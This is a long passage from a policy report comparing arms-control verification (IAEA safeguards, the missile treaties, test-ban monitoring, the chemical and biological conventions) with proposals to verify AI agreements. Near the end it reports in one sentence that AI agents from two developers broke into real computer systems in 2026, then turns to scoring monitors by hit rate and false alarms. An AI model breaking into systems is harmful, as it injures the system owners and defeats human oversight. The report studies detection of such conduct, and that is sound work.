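The agency also limits false alarms. According to the 2001 glossary, the chance that a statistical test will indicate missing material when none is missing is usually 5% or less. At 5%, 1,000 tests at plants with no missing material would produce about 50 false alarms on average. An alarm therefore starts an inquiry, and the agency makes an accusation only if the state cannot account for the difference.

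A determined state can also falsify shipping records, borrow material from another plant while inspectors are visiting, or swap real fuel for dummies. The agency responds with visits at short notice, serial numbers on fuel assemblies, and seals that are hard to counterfeit. It also puts seals on its own cameras. Because each measure can fail, the agency combines them so that a cheating state would have to defeat several at once.

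### Looking for secret sites

These methods worked only on what states had declared. Iraq came close to making a nuclear weapon in secret facilities, some of them next to buildings the agency was inspecting, and outsiders discovered this only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. According to Baker, the diplomats who designed the original agreements had apparently assumed that few countries could build a secret plant, that intelligence agencies would find and report any that were built, and that governments would never accept inspectors roaming their territory.

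After Iraq, the agency started using powers it had neglected, including environmental sampling. An inspector wipes a cloth over a surface, and a laboratory searches the dust for particles of nuclear material. Enriching uranium scatters distinctive particles that are difficult to clean up completely. The agency later used this method at three undeclared sites in Iran and found particles of processed uranium that Iran struggled to explain.

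Governments also negotiated the Additional Protocol, which states can add to their basic agreement. States that do so must declare much more, including uranium mines, factories that make centrifuges, and nuclear research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit these places with 24 hours' notice. They can also ask to take environmental samples almost anywhere in the country, though a state that cannot grant access may offer another way to answer the inspectors' question.

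Inspectors with wider access still need to know where to look. Baker examined four countries where the agency had investigated secret nuclear facilities. In three, Syria, North Korea and Iran, it had learned of the sites mainly or entirely from national intelligence agencies. In the fourth, Iraq, it used special powers the Security Council had granted after the war. The inspectors add credibility, because other governments may dismiss an American satellite photograph as propaganda but find it harder to dismiss a laboratory result from an international body.

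By the end of 2024, 137 states had both a basic agreement and an Additional Protocol in force. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of them. For 61 others, it could conclude this only about declared material, because it was still assessing whether they had any undeclared material. A 2026 statement by the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, gives almost the same figures for 2025, 75 and 63. Proving that a country has no secret sites takes years even when the country cooperates, and a war can stop the work. The IAEA suspended all its field checks in Iran in February 2026 because of the military conflict, and by June it had carried out one routine inspection, at the Bushehr power plant (IAEA, 2026).

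### Counting missiles

The United States and the Soviet Union checked each other's compliance without an international agency. Their first agreements, in 1972, relied on satellites and other national technical means because the Soviets rejected inspections as a cover for espionage. In 1987 the Soviets accepted inspectors under the INF Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. The START I treaty of 1991 extended inspections to long-range weapons, and New START continued them from 2011.

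Under these three treaties, each side gave the other a list of its missiles, with their types, locations and dimensions, and updated it as missiles moved or were destroyed. Detail makes such a list easier to test. If Russia declares a number for each base, the United States can find a false one by visiting a single base, whereas to disprove a national total it would need to know about most of Russia's bases.

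Each side then used satellites to check the list. Both promised not to interfere with these checks, for instance by jamming the satellites or hiding mobile missiles under nets. Some rules required a side to open the roof of a shelter so that the other could see inside.

Inspectors could visit declared bases up to a yearly limit, which ranged from 10 to 28 visits depending on the treaty. Much of their work required little more than counting and measuring with a tape. Under New START, the hosts opened the front end of a missile but kept a soft cover over the warheads, so the inspectors could count the bulges without seeing the warheads' design. The hosts escorted the inspectors throughout and could examine their equipment beforehand.

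Together, the INF Treaty and START I also put permanent monitors outside three missile factories. About 30 people from the other country lived near each factory, watched the fence and measured any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile. They weren't allowed into the factory. New START dropped this arrangement, reportedly because it was expensive and revealed little.

Even honest parties disagree about what a treaty means. START I therefore set up a joint commission of diplomats, officers and technical experts that met privately several times a year, and New START had a similar one. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, report that both sides had to agree to settle anything, and that they did resolve their disputes over START I. The New START commission stopped meeting after October 2021, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in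 2023, three years before the treaty expired.

### Listening for nuclear tests

The test-ban network is the least intrusive of the three because it mostly monitors from a distance. It has about 300 stations of four kinds around the world. Seismic stations detect waves in the ground, hydroacoustic stations detect sound in the ocean, infrasound stations detect very low-frequency sound in the air, and radionuclide stations sample the air for radioactive particles.

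Analysts locate an explosion by comparing when its ground waves reach different stations. If a wave travels 8 km a second and reaches one station 50 seconds before another, the explosion was 400 km closer to the first. Readings from more stations narrow down the location. To estimate where radioactive particles came from, analysts run a model of the world's winds backwards. The particles also help to show that an event detected from ground waves was nuclear.

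The network serves the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has not entered into force because some of the 44 countries that must ratify it have not done so. If the treaty took effect, at least 30 of the 51 members of its executive council would have to approve an inspection of a suspicious site. The stations operate anyway, since a country can host a sensor on its own land without a treaty in force. Baker puts spending on verification at roughly $100 million in 2020.

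This precedent is encouraging for people who want to prepare checks on AI before governments agree on limits. Panda likewise recommends doing the technical work now, even if a political opening seems unlikely, and proposes an exchange between verification experts. But training an AI model is harder to detect from abroad than a nuclear test, which sends seismic waves into other countries.

### Chemical and biological weapons

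The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention each ban a whole class of weapons, but only the chemical convention has inspectors. It took effect in 1997 and has 193 member states. Its agency, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, carries out routine inspections and watches states destroy their declared stockpiles. On paper, a member that suspects another can also demand a challenge inspection, which the agency can start within 12 hours of giving notice. The accused state cannot refuse the inspection, and stopping it takes a three-quarters vote of the executive council.

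The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 and has 187 parties, but it includes no formal means of verification. Since 1987 members have been supposed to send annual reports on their laboratories, defence programmes and unusual outbreaks of disease. A support unit of three people handles the paperwork, and nobody has the job of checking whether the reports are true.

The Soviet Union was a party to that convention while it ran Biopreparat, a secret weapons programme that employed more than 50,000 people between 1973 and 1991. The programme produced anthrax and smallpox, and prepared some agents for delivery by intercontinental missile. The convention did nothing to expose it. Western governments learned its size from two senior scientists who defected, Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989 and Ken Alibek in 1992.

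Wasil and colleagues conclude from such cases that verification is essential to an international agreement. Biopreparat shows that signatures and self-reporting are not enough, but it is weaker evidence that inspectors would have caught the programme. When the United States rejected a proposed inspection protocol for the biological convention in 2001, its ambassador argued that a cheating country could still hide a great deal in facilities it did not have to declare. American officials also worried about companies' trade secrets. The convention may lack inspectors partly because biology is harder to inspect, since a laboratory that makes vaccines uses many of the same tools as one that makes weapons.

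Chemical inspections also have limits. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and continued to use chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons established that it had, but the UN Security Council was too divided to do much about it.

### A record of no known major failures

Baker's paper makes the most careful argument that verification has worked. He divided nuclear agreements into three groups: agreements against the spread of weapons, limits on American and Soviet or Russian missiles, and test bans. In each group, he looked for serious violations missed by the strongest verification system that states had widely adopted, and he found no known major failures.

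The strongest system for detecting the spread of nuclear weapons is safeguards with an Additional Protocol. Baker took a published list of seven countries that had pursued nuclear weapons while belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and compared the dates of their programmes with the dates on which they had accepted a protocol. Only Iran's programme overlapped with a protocol, and the International Atomic Energy Agency detected undeclared activity there, though it could not establish the details.

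For missiles, Baker found one allegation of secret, serious cheating under the INF Treaty, START I and New START. The United States accused Russia of testing a missile that the INF Treaty banned, about five years after Russia began developing it. Baker counts this as a tentative success because the missile may have been impossible to identify earlier and Russia had deployed fewer than 100 of them five years after the accusation. The Soviet Union had more than 15 times as many intermediate-range missiles before the treaty. A stricter judge could call five years a long time to miss a banned weapon.

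The test-ban monitoring network detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests. A network that caught only half of all tests would have less than a 2% chance of catching six in a row, so this record is fairly strong evidence that the network catches more than half. But North Korea announced its tests, and a state trying to hide a small one might be more likely to avoid detection.

The older, weaker systems failed in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria, which all built secret facilities while under basic safeguards agreements. By choosing the strongest system in each group, Baker partly selected those that governments had already repaired after such failures. The repaired systems have also faced very few attempts to beat them. A system with only a 50% chance of catching each violation would still catch three out of three one time in eight.

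Baker acknowledges that the public would not know about violations that states kept secret. He thinks there are probably few of these, because governments that build a bomb usually want others to know, and old programmes are often revealed when leaders change. The record is consistent with strong verification having deterred cheating, but also with few states having wanted to cheat. It supports the modest claim that great powers have accepted intrusive checks, which have worked tolerably well for decades.

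### Lessons for AI

Baker, who did most of this research as a contractor for OpenAI, applies the record of nuclear arms control to AI agreements that set rules for training large models with thousands of specialised chips. He expects objections about secrets, cost and the lack of legal precedent, and argues that nuclear inspectors overcame difficulties about as large. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their missile bases were, which was surely as sensitive as the location of a data centre. Verification also has an advantage in AI that it lacks in nuclear arms control, because only a few companies can make the most advanced chips, whereas uranium comes from many places.

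His optimism depends on engineers developing affordable ways to check chips without exposing what companies do with them, and on governments setting up a modest verification system early, with powers they could expand later. Strong nuclear verification grew this way. The IAEA began with research reactors, moved on to all declared nuclear facilities in a country, and started searching for secret ones only after Iraq's secret nuclear program was discovered. Some of its later improvements needed only a majority vote, and these spread much faster than those that each country had to ratify.

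Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, goes through the agency's methods one at a time. The paper covers 24 tools and judges how hard each would be to adapt to AI, technically and politically, how much international cooperation it would need and how soon it could start. Krawec discusses three of them at length:

| IAEA tool | AI version | Feasibility |
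|---|---|---|
| Database of open sources | A public collection of model releases, research papers, leaks, patents and chip shipments | High |
| Voluntary reporting | Developers publish more about their computing use, safety tests and incidents | Medium |
| List of all nuclear material at a site | A confidential list of all the hardware in a data centre | Low |

The database could start soonest because researchers could build one for AI without needing anyone's permission or waiting for a government. The IAEA's own version collects news, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day. Software ranks each item by likely relevance, and analysts spend between five minutes and an hour a day confirming or discarding items. The hardware list rates low because it would need a central body with the power to demand it.

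These ratings are Krawec's judgements, and the easiest tools are also the easiest to fool. A company that wanted to hide a training run would leave it out of its voluntary reports and try to keep it out of the news. In the nuclear system, public information is useful largely because analysts can compare it with what the state declares and what inspectors find. Krawec makes this comparison of separate sources central to the approach. An AI database could still identify a building that deserves a closer look, but somebody would then need the right to inspect it.

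An inspection agency also needs a governing board and a way to share power among its members. The IAEA's board has 35 member states. Thirteen hold seats because of their advanced nuclear technology, and the other 22 are elected with attention to regional balance. Wasil and colleagues think an AI body would also need to give the leading powers extra weight without excluding other states. They warn against requiring consensus for every decision, since Russia has used that rule to block updates to the control lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their limits on exports of arms and sensitive technology.

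They also want strong technical staff, who would have to notice when a new discovery makes the rules out of date. Good engineers may not want a job that is only policing. American officials raised this problem in 1946, while planning international control of atomic energy, and suggested that the same organisation should also do constructive research. Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?*, adds that the IAEA has an emergency centre that passes on information and requests for help during a nuclear accident. An AI agency with a similar centre could handle warnings as well as inspections.

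Wasil doesn't expect countries to comply forever. He sees an agreement as a way to buy time for safety research, perhaps 10, 30 or 50 years. On that view, an inspection system would be worth having even if it eventually collapsed, as long as researchers used the time well.

### Why some agreements have stronger checks

If governments matched their checks to the danger, the deadliest weapons would have the toughest inspections. Wan, Miars and colleagues, in *Trust but Quantify*, tested this idea on 31 arms-control agreements using a database at Uppsala University in Sweden. They gave each agreement a verification score from 0 to 100, based on six features:

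- how many checking mechanisms it has
- how deep inspectors' access goes
- whether inspections start automatically or a state can delay or refuse them
- how many stages of a weapon's life the checks cover
- whether the inspectors are independent of the parties
- whether it provides for national technical means, such as satellites

The number of mechanisms and the depth of access have the highest weights, at 2 each. Automatic inspections and coverage of the weapon's life cycle each have a weight of 1.5.

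| Agreement | Score |
|---|---|
| START I | 58.69 |
| New START | 56.84 |
| INF Treaty | 53.74 |
| Iran nuclear deal of 2015 | 48.82 |
| Open Skies, which allowed observation flights | 36.47 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17.35 |
| Seabed Treaty | 13.82 |

Agreements on high-risk weapons scored about 14 points more on average than those on low-risk ones, so danger seems to matter. But there are large exceptions, most strikingly the biological convention. Wan and colleagues think politics explains the differences better. The American and Soviet treaties scored highest because the two sides had equal reason and ability to demand strict checks from each other, while agreements among many countries tended to be weaker even when the weapons were just as dangerous.

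The Iran deal does not fit this explanation well. It ranks fourth, yet it was lopsided, with world powers lifting sanctions and inspectors examining Iran. Strong pressure on one side may sometimes work as well as equality. The scores also depend on the weights, which users of the online tool can change, and the work came out of a two-day research event in April 2026. Most importantly, the scores measure what an agreement provides for, so a treaty could score well even if violations went undetected.

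Wan and colleagues expect reporting duties and checks with a set trigger to be much easier to obtain than deep access to AI models and training data. Their explanation gives some reason to hope that the United States and China could agree to more than this, because they are closer to equals in AI than any other pair of countries. Each has secrets to protect and would want to see the other's.

### Access in return for inspection

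Most countries in the Non-Proliferation Treaty were never going to build a bomb, and inspections took time and reduced their privacy. They accepted inspections partly because a state that gives up nuclear weapons and lets inspectors in can expect help with peaceful nuclear technology. CyberScoop's *Does the world need an arms control treaty for AI?* (2023) quotes Carl Robichaud of Longview Philanthropy, which funds work on nuclear and other extreme risks, saying that most states are "in it for the carrots". They seek the International Atomic Energy Agency's help with everything from cancer radiotherapy to planning power stations. The chemical weapons agency likewise offers its members training and support for peaceful chemistry.

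Countries without nuclear weapons feared that inspections would unfairly disadvantage their power industries, so the nuclear-armed states offered to open their own commercial plants to the agency. Baker reports that this offer was critical in easing the worry. An AI agreement that allowed inspections of data centres in Brazil but not in Virginia would probably raise the same concern.

Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, has proposed a version of the arms-control model for AI. Governments would control where advanced chips go, license the data centres that train models and monitor who is training the most capable models. Countries that joined would get easier access to powerful models for peaceful purposes. A scientist there could use a model for drug discovery, for example, but not to design a biological weapon.

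Robichaud doubts that the reward for joining would be large enough. Nuclear power needs huge investments and rare expertise, which many countries cannot obtain without help. But AI companies already want to sell their products worldwide, and he sees no clear market failure for an international agency to correct. Anyone can also copy a leaked model, so a country could use one without joining.

The US government has since restricted exports of chips and, briefly, of Anthropic's newest models, which shows that a government can withhold some of the reward. A country that fears being cut off might accept inspections in exchange for a guaranteed supply. But the guarantee would have to be dependable, and an American president who can suspend access within days would find it hard to offer that.

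The bargain also suits some countries better than others. It could attract states that want to use advanced AI but cannot build it. China can build its own, so access to American models would be a weaker inducement, although it might value access to chips. The United States and the Soviet Union mainly gained each other's restraint from their missile treaties, and the United States and China would have to want the same from an AI agreement.

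## The case against the arms-control comparison

Even if Washington and Beijing came to want restraint from each other, sceptics doubt that they could learn how to get it from arms control. The sceptics have four reasons, which people on both sides of the debate tend to conflate. AI may be unsuited to inspection. The companies and governments that control it may refuse to be inspected. Inspection may mostly benefit powerful states. And nuclear arms control, the proposed model for AI, is itself in decline. A good answer to one objection may not address the others. Proving that inspectors could count AI chips, for example, would not show that President Trump would let them.

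### What an inspector could measure

Nuclear inspectors track plutonium and uranium because nobody can make a bomb without them. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) that AI has no such ingredient. They describe the nuclear system as essentially an export cartel, in which a group of states supplies material to countries that want power stations and withholds it from those that want weapons. A cartel works only if buyers can't get the material elsewhere. Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to nuclear material, but smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of them into China, Chinese companies may learn to make their own, and better algorithms get more out of each chip.

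A trained model is even harder to control. Inspectors can keep accounts of plutonium because a plant that ships 90 kg has 90 kg less. But a company that sends its model's weights to another country still has the model, so a stocktake would find nothing missing.

Horowitz and Kahn also point out that a state either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't, and that even a crude one changes its position in the world. AI becomes more useful by degrees. Nuclear inspectors can focus on preventing the first bomb, while AI inspectors would have to choose a threshold along a continuum. According to a comparison in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), the advantages of AI also don't plateau. A country that can already destroy its enemy several times over gains little from another hundred warheads, which makes a cap on warheads easier to accept than a cap on AI.

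Inspectors would also struggle to tell good uses of AI from bad. Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, contrast sarin, a nerve agent with no civilian use, with a cluster of chips that can train medical models or cyberweapons. An inspector who finds sarin has found a violation, but one who finds the chips must still judge whether what they are producing is dangerous. The Arms Control Association's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) draws on work by Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, which suggests that restraint is harder when military and civilian uses are difficult to distinguish and when both the armed forces and the economy depend on the technology. AI has both properties. An inspector also could not learn from examining a model who uses it, what information it can reach or what decisions people let it shape, and the same article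 notes that the threat depends far more on these than on the model.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) contrasts inspecting AI models with inspecting missiles under the INF Treaty. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked identical from outside. Inspectors told them apart with a radiation detector, because their warheads gave off different patterns of neutrons. Trained experts from either country could check the result against the same standard. No comparable instrument measures a model's chance of causing harm. Fujimoto and Benz judge that mechanistic interpretability, the study of what the parts of a neural network do, can't yet produce evidence that the whole field would accept as conclusive.

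They nevertheless support arms control for military AI, and want AI researchers to help invent the missing measurements. Others propose measuring something easier. According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), governments could probably check AI work in data centres within a few years with a serious effort, but checking AI inside mobile devices and weapons would face severe political obstacles. Daley also argues for monitoring large training runs, which need so many chips and so much power that they leave evidence before the model is finished.

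But computing power is only a stand-in for danger, and a fixed limit on it becomes less useful over time. Suppose a treaty forbids training runs above 10^26 operations, and algorithms become twice as efficient every year. After three years, a legal run could produce a model that would have taken 8 × 10^26 operations when the treaty began. Daley adds that a model can also gain abilities by doing more computation while it answers a question, without a new training run. The parties would have to keep revising both the limit and what it covers.

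The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich rejects sceptics' common assumption that nuclear technology, unlike AI, has a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, Röhrlich, who has written a history of the International Atomic Energy Agency, writes that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons were disputes about where the line was. States drew it through long political, legal and technical negotiations, and they adopted the tools they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones. They still disagree about where the line is. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) records the American delegate accusing Iran of enriching uranium to levels with no civilian purpose, and Iran's delegate rejecting the claim that his country had been two weeks from a weapon.

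If Röhrlich is right, AI negotiators don't need to find a natural line before they start. But they would still lack an equivalent of the enrichment level, which both sides can measure with instruments once diplomats agree on a limit. They could agree on a number of chips or operations, which inspectors can count, but that number is a poor guide to danger. A score on a test of dangerous abilities is a better guide, but it depends on who runs the test and how hard they try. The argument about the object therefore holds for finished models, which anyone with the weights can copy, and for AI built into weapons. It is much weaker for the largest training runs, at least while these need thousands of chips.

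Horowitz and Kahn prefer to build on bodies that set standards for widely available technology, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization and the US Food and Drug Administration. These bodies suit companies that want permission to sell a product, but they would be less help against a government that had secretly broken a promise, which is the problem arms-control inspectors deal with. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that many of their comparisons don't depend on a close likeness between the two technologies. Some authors borrow terms for describing rivalry. Others treat a nuclear failure as a warning, in which case the differences are part of the lesson. These uses justify the comparison as a way of thinking about AI, but they don't justify a plan to copy the IAEA.

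### Companies and governments that don't want limits

Governments built nuclear weapons and still control them, whereas private companies build the leading AI models. A government that signed an AI treaty would therefore be making promises about technology that belongs to others. The difference in who builds the technology is one of three that Fujimoto and Benz take from Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and the political scientist Graham Allison. The other two are that AI is digital and that it changes faster than diplomats negotiate.

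Unlike an army, a company can respond to strict checks by moving to a country with looser rules, as *Signed but Not Sealed* (Sánchez García, Silva and colleagues, 2026) points out. The paper mentions that Meta withheld a model from the EU and that dozens of firms asked Brussels in 2025 to delay the AI Act. But its search of the Uppsala arms-control database found no sign that tough checks deter states from ratifying treaties they have signed. If anything, states were slightly more likely to ratify treaties with more verification. This is somewhat reassuring, but the number of checking mechanisms is a rough measure of how intrusive a treaty is, and governments that found the checks intolerable would probably never have signed.

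Inspectors have also dealt with private owners before. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers the chemical industry, and Leklem and Maheshwari would model an AI inspectorate on its agency partly for that reason. But they expect hiring to be difficult, because inspectors at the nuclear and chemical agencies earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a frontier AI company may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Paying 150 AI inspectors $1 million each would cost $150 million a year, about what the IAEA spent on all its verification in 2022. That is a lot for an international agency but very little for the AI industry, so governments could fix this problem if they wanted to.

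The speed of AI development is a harder problem to fix. Chemical inspectors can still largely use procedures from 1997 because chemical weapons have hardly changed. Leklem and Maheshwari expect AI inspectors to need new procedures constantly, because AI advances in cycles of six to 24 months. Perry World House (2026), a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, considers the obstacles of speed and private ownership real but "frequently overstated". Armed forces adopt new technology slowly, so an agreement on military AI would go out of date more slowly than the models do. Companies have also published some of their standards and testing methods, which negotiators can refer to more easily than to a secret weapons programme. But Perry World House is concerned with AI and nuclear risk, and slow military adoption would not help a limit on training, which would apply to the companies that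 are moving fastest.

The two leading governments may not want any limits on AI. At the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump said "we oppose any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). He called the technology almost completely good, with some bad elements that needed careful managing. He has repeatedly warned that international governance could hold the United States back in its race with China. Xi called for cooperation on AI risks that day, but the Chinese account of his remarks describes no specific mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

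Trump's statement makes the United States very unlikely to join an international AI agency while he is president. It doesn't clearly rule out a deal with China alone, but the "joint guardrails" he promised after meeting Xi fall far short of letting Chinese inspectors into an American data centre.

Some American hawks would welcome the refusal. The National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank, says that treating AI as a class of weapons that states can count and cap is a category error. It argues that China trails in leading models and the hardware to run them, and so would gain from slowing everyone else down.

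Daley, who wants verification to succeed, also worries that if a large enough lead in AI became permanent, the leader would have no reason to accept even monitoring, because monitoring would give its rival a warning. Some nuclear agreements, by contrast, depended partly on both sides accepting that they were evenly matched and that each could destroy the other. He therefore calls the comparison "methodological, not strategic", meaning that AI negotiators can borrow the techniques of arms control but can't count on states having the same motives to use them.

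The early nuclear years support his argument. In 1946, when it alone had the bomb, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. Some of the work Hatz reviews concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and that the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable.

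Yet governments have often limited things they wanted. The United States and the Soviet Union kept thousands of nuclear weapons and still agreed to limit how many they had. The shock of Hiroshima has no equivalent in AI, but Röhrlich also thinks it too simple to say that this shock persuaded leaders to stop the bomb from spreading. Several early figures in nuclear policy believed that nobody could stop the spread. When President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in 1953, he also wanted to legitimise nuclear technology and shape the new world order. A government that hoped to lead in AI could support an inspectorate for similar reasons, though setting one up might take a long time. The IAEA opened 12 years after the first bombs, and in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, McNamara (2024) estimates that a working non-proliferation treaty took about 25 years.

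The sceptics' strongest point is the one about a decisive lead, because better instruments would not resolve it. Whether it applies depends on what the two governments believe. Daley thinks a bargain is most plausible when neither government can be sure that a temporary lead will last, because each then has some reason to give up a little secrecy in return for warning of what the other is doing.

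### Who inspects and who answers

Other critics accept that inspection can work but ask whom it benefits. A small team at a hackathon on AI safety in the Global South examined this question using the 128 agreements in the Uppsala database, which date from 1817 to 2021. The team coded each agreement for access (the authority to see and inspect), recourse (the ability to challenge a finding) and burden (the weight of reporting and compliance). Access and burden rose almost together, while recourse lagged behind both, so inspected states took on more duties without gaining a matching right to challenge findings.

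Access and burden rise together almost automatically, because one party's right to inspect a factory is another party's duty to open it. The lag in recourse is more informative. Suppose one treaty requires only a yearly report, while another adds cameras and inspections at 24 hours' notice, and under both an accused state can only raise the matter at a meeting. Inspectors have many more chances to make a mistaken finding under the second treaty, but the accused state has no better way to contest it.

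The coding doesn't record who carries the burden, which is what these critics care about most. It records whether a mechanism exists, so a mechanism that two equals use on each other can score the same as one that strong states use on weak ones. The Non-Proliferation Treaty therefore looks fairly mild, although it subjects states without nuclear weapons to inspection while five others keep their arsenals. The sample also includes only agreements that states accepted, so it can't show how many proposals failed because they offered the inspected side too little.

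Among the arms-control agreements studied, the two-party ones had most of the inspection and heavy duties, while the broader ones offered more consultation but weaker powers to inspect. An "IAEA for AI" would have many members, and most of them might get a seat and a way to file complaints while the few countries with the AI chips kept the real authority.

Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues (2026), in *Who Watches?*, found something more encouraging when they examined 99 verification arrangements in the same database. In 58 of the 61 arrangements in two-party agreements, the parties checked each other. International bodies were responsible for only 21% of all the arrangements but for nine of the 13 that dealt with challenges, so an accused state would usually face an institution rather than its accuser. Thirteen is a small number, however, and the right to demand an inspection achieves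 little if nobody uses it. Leklem and Maheshwari note that states have not made formal challenges when a great power protected the suspect. They propose that unusual computing activity trigger an AI inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation.

An AI agreement might also distribute the burden differently from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Limits on the largest training runs would mainly affect the United States and China, because most countries have no data centre big enough to exceed them. The treaty's imbalance would return if the agreement also restricted who could buy chips. Hatz describes a proposal called "Chips for Peace", whose members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits broadly and restrict essential supplies to countries that did not take part. She notes that clubs of advanced states risk dividing the world, a criticism that people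 also make of the nuclear system.

The critics add that lopsided systems don't last, and cite India, which refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because it considered it discriminatory, and built a bomb. But the treaty has been in force since 1970 and has 191 parties, so an unfair bargain can survive for a long time. Their argument is most useful to the drafters of an AI agreement, who could entitle an accused state to see the evidence, give it time to reply and let it appeal to a panel that its accuser does not control. Inspection would still be possible with these protections.

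### The decline of nuclear arms control

New START, which limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, expired on 5 February 2026. That left no treaty capping such weapons for the first time since 1972, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Russia had offered to respect the limits for another year without verification, and Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but no agreement was in place when the treaty expired. That day he called for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty". The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) found no active negotiations on one.

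In May 2026, the five-yearly review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that a major obstacle was a line saying that Iran can never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on the line, but Iran rejected it and objected that the text no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. The five recognised nuclear powers worked together to remove specific commitments to reduce their arsenals. The first draft also mentioned keeping human control over nuclear weapons, which the United States and China had both affirmed in 2024, but the United Nations record shows that the final draft did not.

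When Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen in November, they declared that a nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that they set no date for the dialogue and announced no arms-control talks. China still rejects three-way reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than those of the United States and Russia.

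The decline in arms-control verification began long before 2026. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Tefera, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) sorts the 128 agreements by whether they have verification, reports that nobody checks, consultation, or no oversight at all. Nearly 40% have no oversight. States concluded 17 new agreements with verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s, one of which was New START. Tefera and colleagues think that strong verification is possible only when rivals feel very vulnerable but trust each other enough to act, and that the last such moment has passed.

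These setbacks are a bad sign for an early AI treaty, but they are weak evidence that verification failed. After Russia stopped sharing data under New START in 2023, American officials continued to assess its forces using satellites and other intelligence. They concluded that Russia had not gone far above the treaty's limits, although it may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024. The two governments let the treaty lapse for political reasons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty remains legally binding even when its review conferences end without an agreed document.

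The present political climate would hinder verification of AI more than verification of nuclear weapons. The Federation of American Scientists considers it implausible that American, Russian or Chinese inspectors will work on each other's territory in the near future. One of its analysts has helped design a system that would use satellites to count missile launchers and track bombers. A satellite can also find a data centre, but it can't show what the chips inside are doing.

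Governments have also become less willing to keep arms control separate from their other disputes. Russia refuses to negotiate unless its relations with the United States improve more broadly, and in 2024 China suspended nuclear talks over American trade restrictions and arms sales to Taiwan. An AI agreement would be exposed to the same disputes, especially because AI chips are among the goods the United States restricts.

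Tefera and colleagues suggest that willing states could negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons without the great powers, as they did on cluster munitions. In 2007 a group of states frustrated with a deadlocked UN forum agreed on a goal before negotiating, set a two-year deadline, allowed votes and included campaign groups. The resulting convention has 111 signatories. The United States, Russia and China are not among them, and Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions. A similar treaty might restrain countries that could otherwise buy or build autonomous weapons, but a treaty on the largest AI models would achieve little without the United States and China.

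Even an American president who wanted a treaty would struggle to get the required support of two-thirds of the Senate, which rejected the nuclear test ban in 1999. Sánchez García and colleagues note that negotiators avoided such a vote on the 2015 Iran deal by making it a political agreement, and that Trump later withdrew from it. The planned incident channel with China and the understanding on human control of military AI are also political commitments, so a later president could abandon them just as easily.

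## Can warning signs be recognised before harm is done?

Governments' promises to warn each other about AI, or to restrain it, are useful only if somebody recognises the danger in time. Until 2026, the evidence on whether people can do this came mostly from other fields and from laboratory tests. That year, AI agents from two leading developers broke into real computer systems. The break-ins were the first serious practical test of detection, and there are records of who noticed them and when.

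### Scoring a warning system

The three most important measurements of a warning system are its hit rate, false-alarm rate and lead time. The hit rate is the share of real dangers that the system catches, the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless events that it flags by mistake, and the lead time is how long before the harm the warning comes. A system can do perfectly on one of these and still be useless, for example by flagging everything, which gives a hit rate of 100%, or by flagging nothing, which gives no false alarms.

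When dangerous events are rare, even a good monitor produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a monitor examines 10,000 events in a month, 10 of which are dangerous. If it catches 90% of the dangerous events and wrongly flags 1% of the other 9,990, it will miss one dangerous event and raise 9 true alarms and about 100 false ones. Only about one alarm in 12 will be real.

| Monitor | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
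|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
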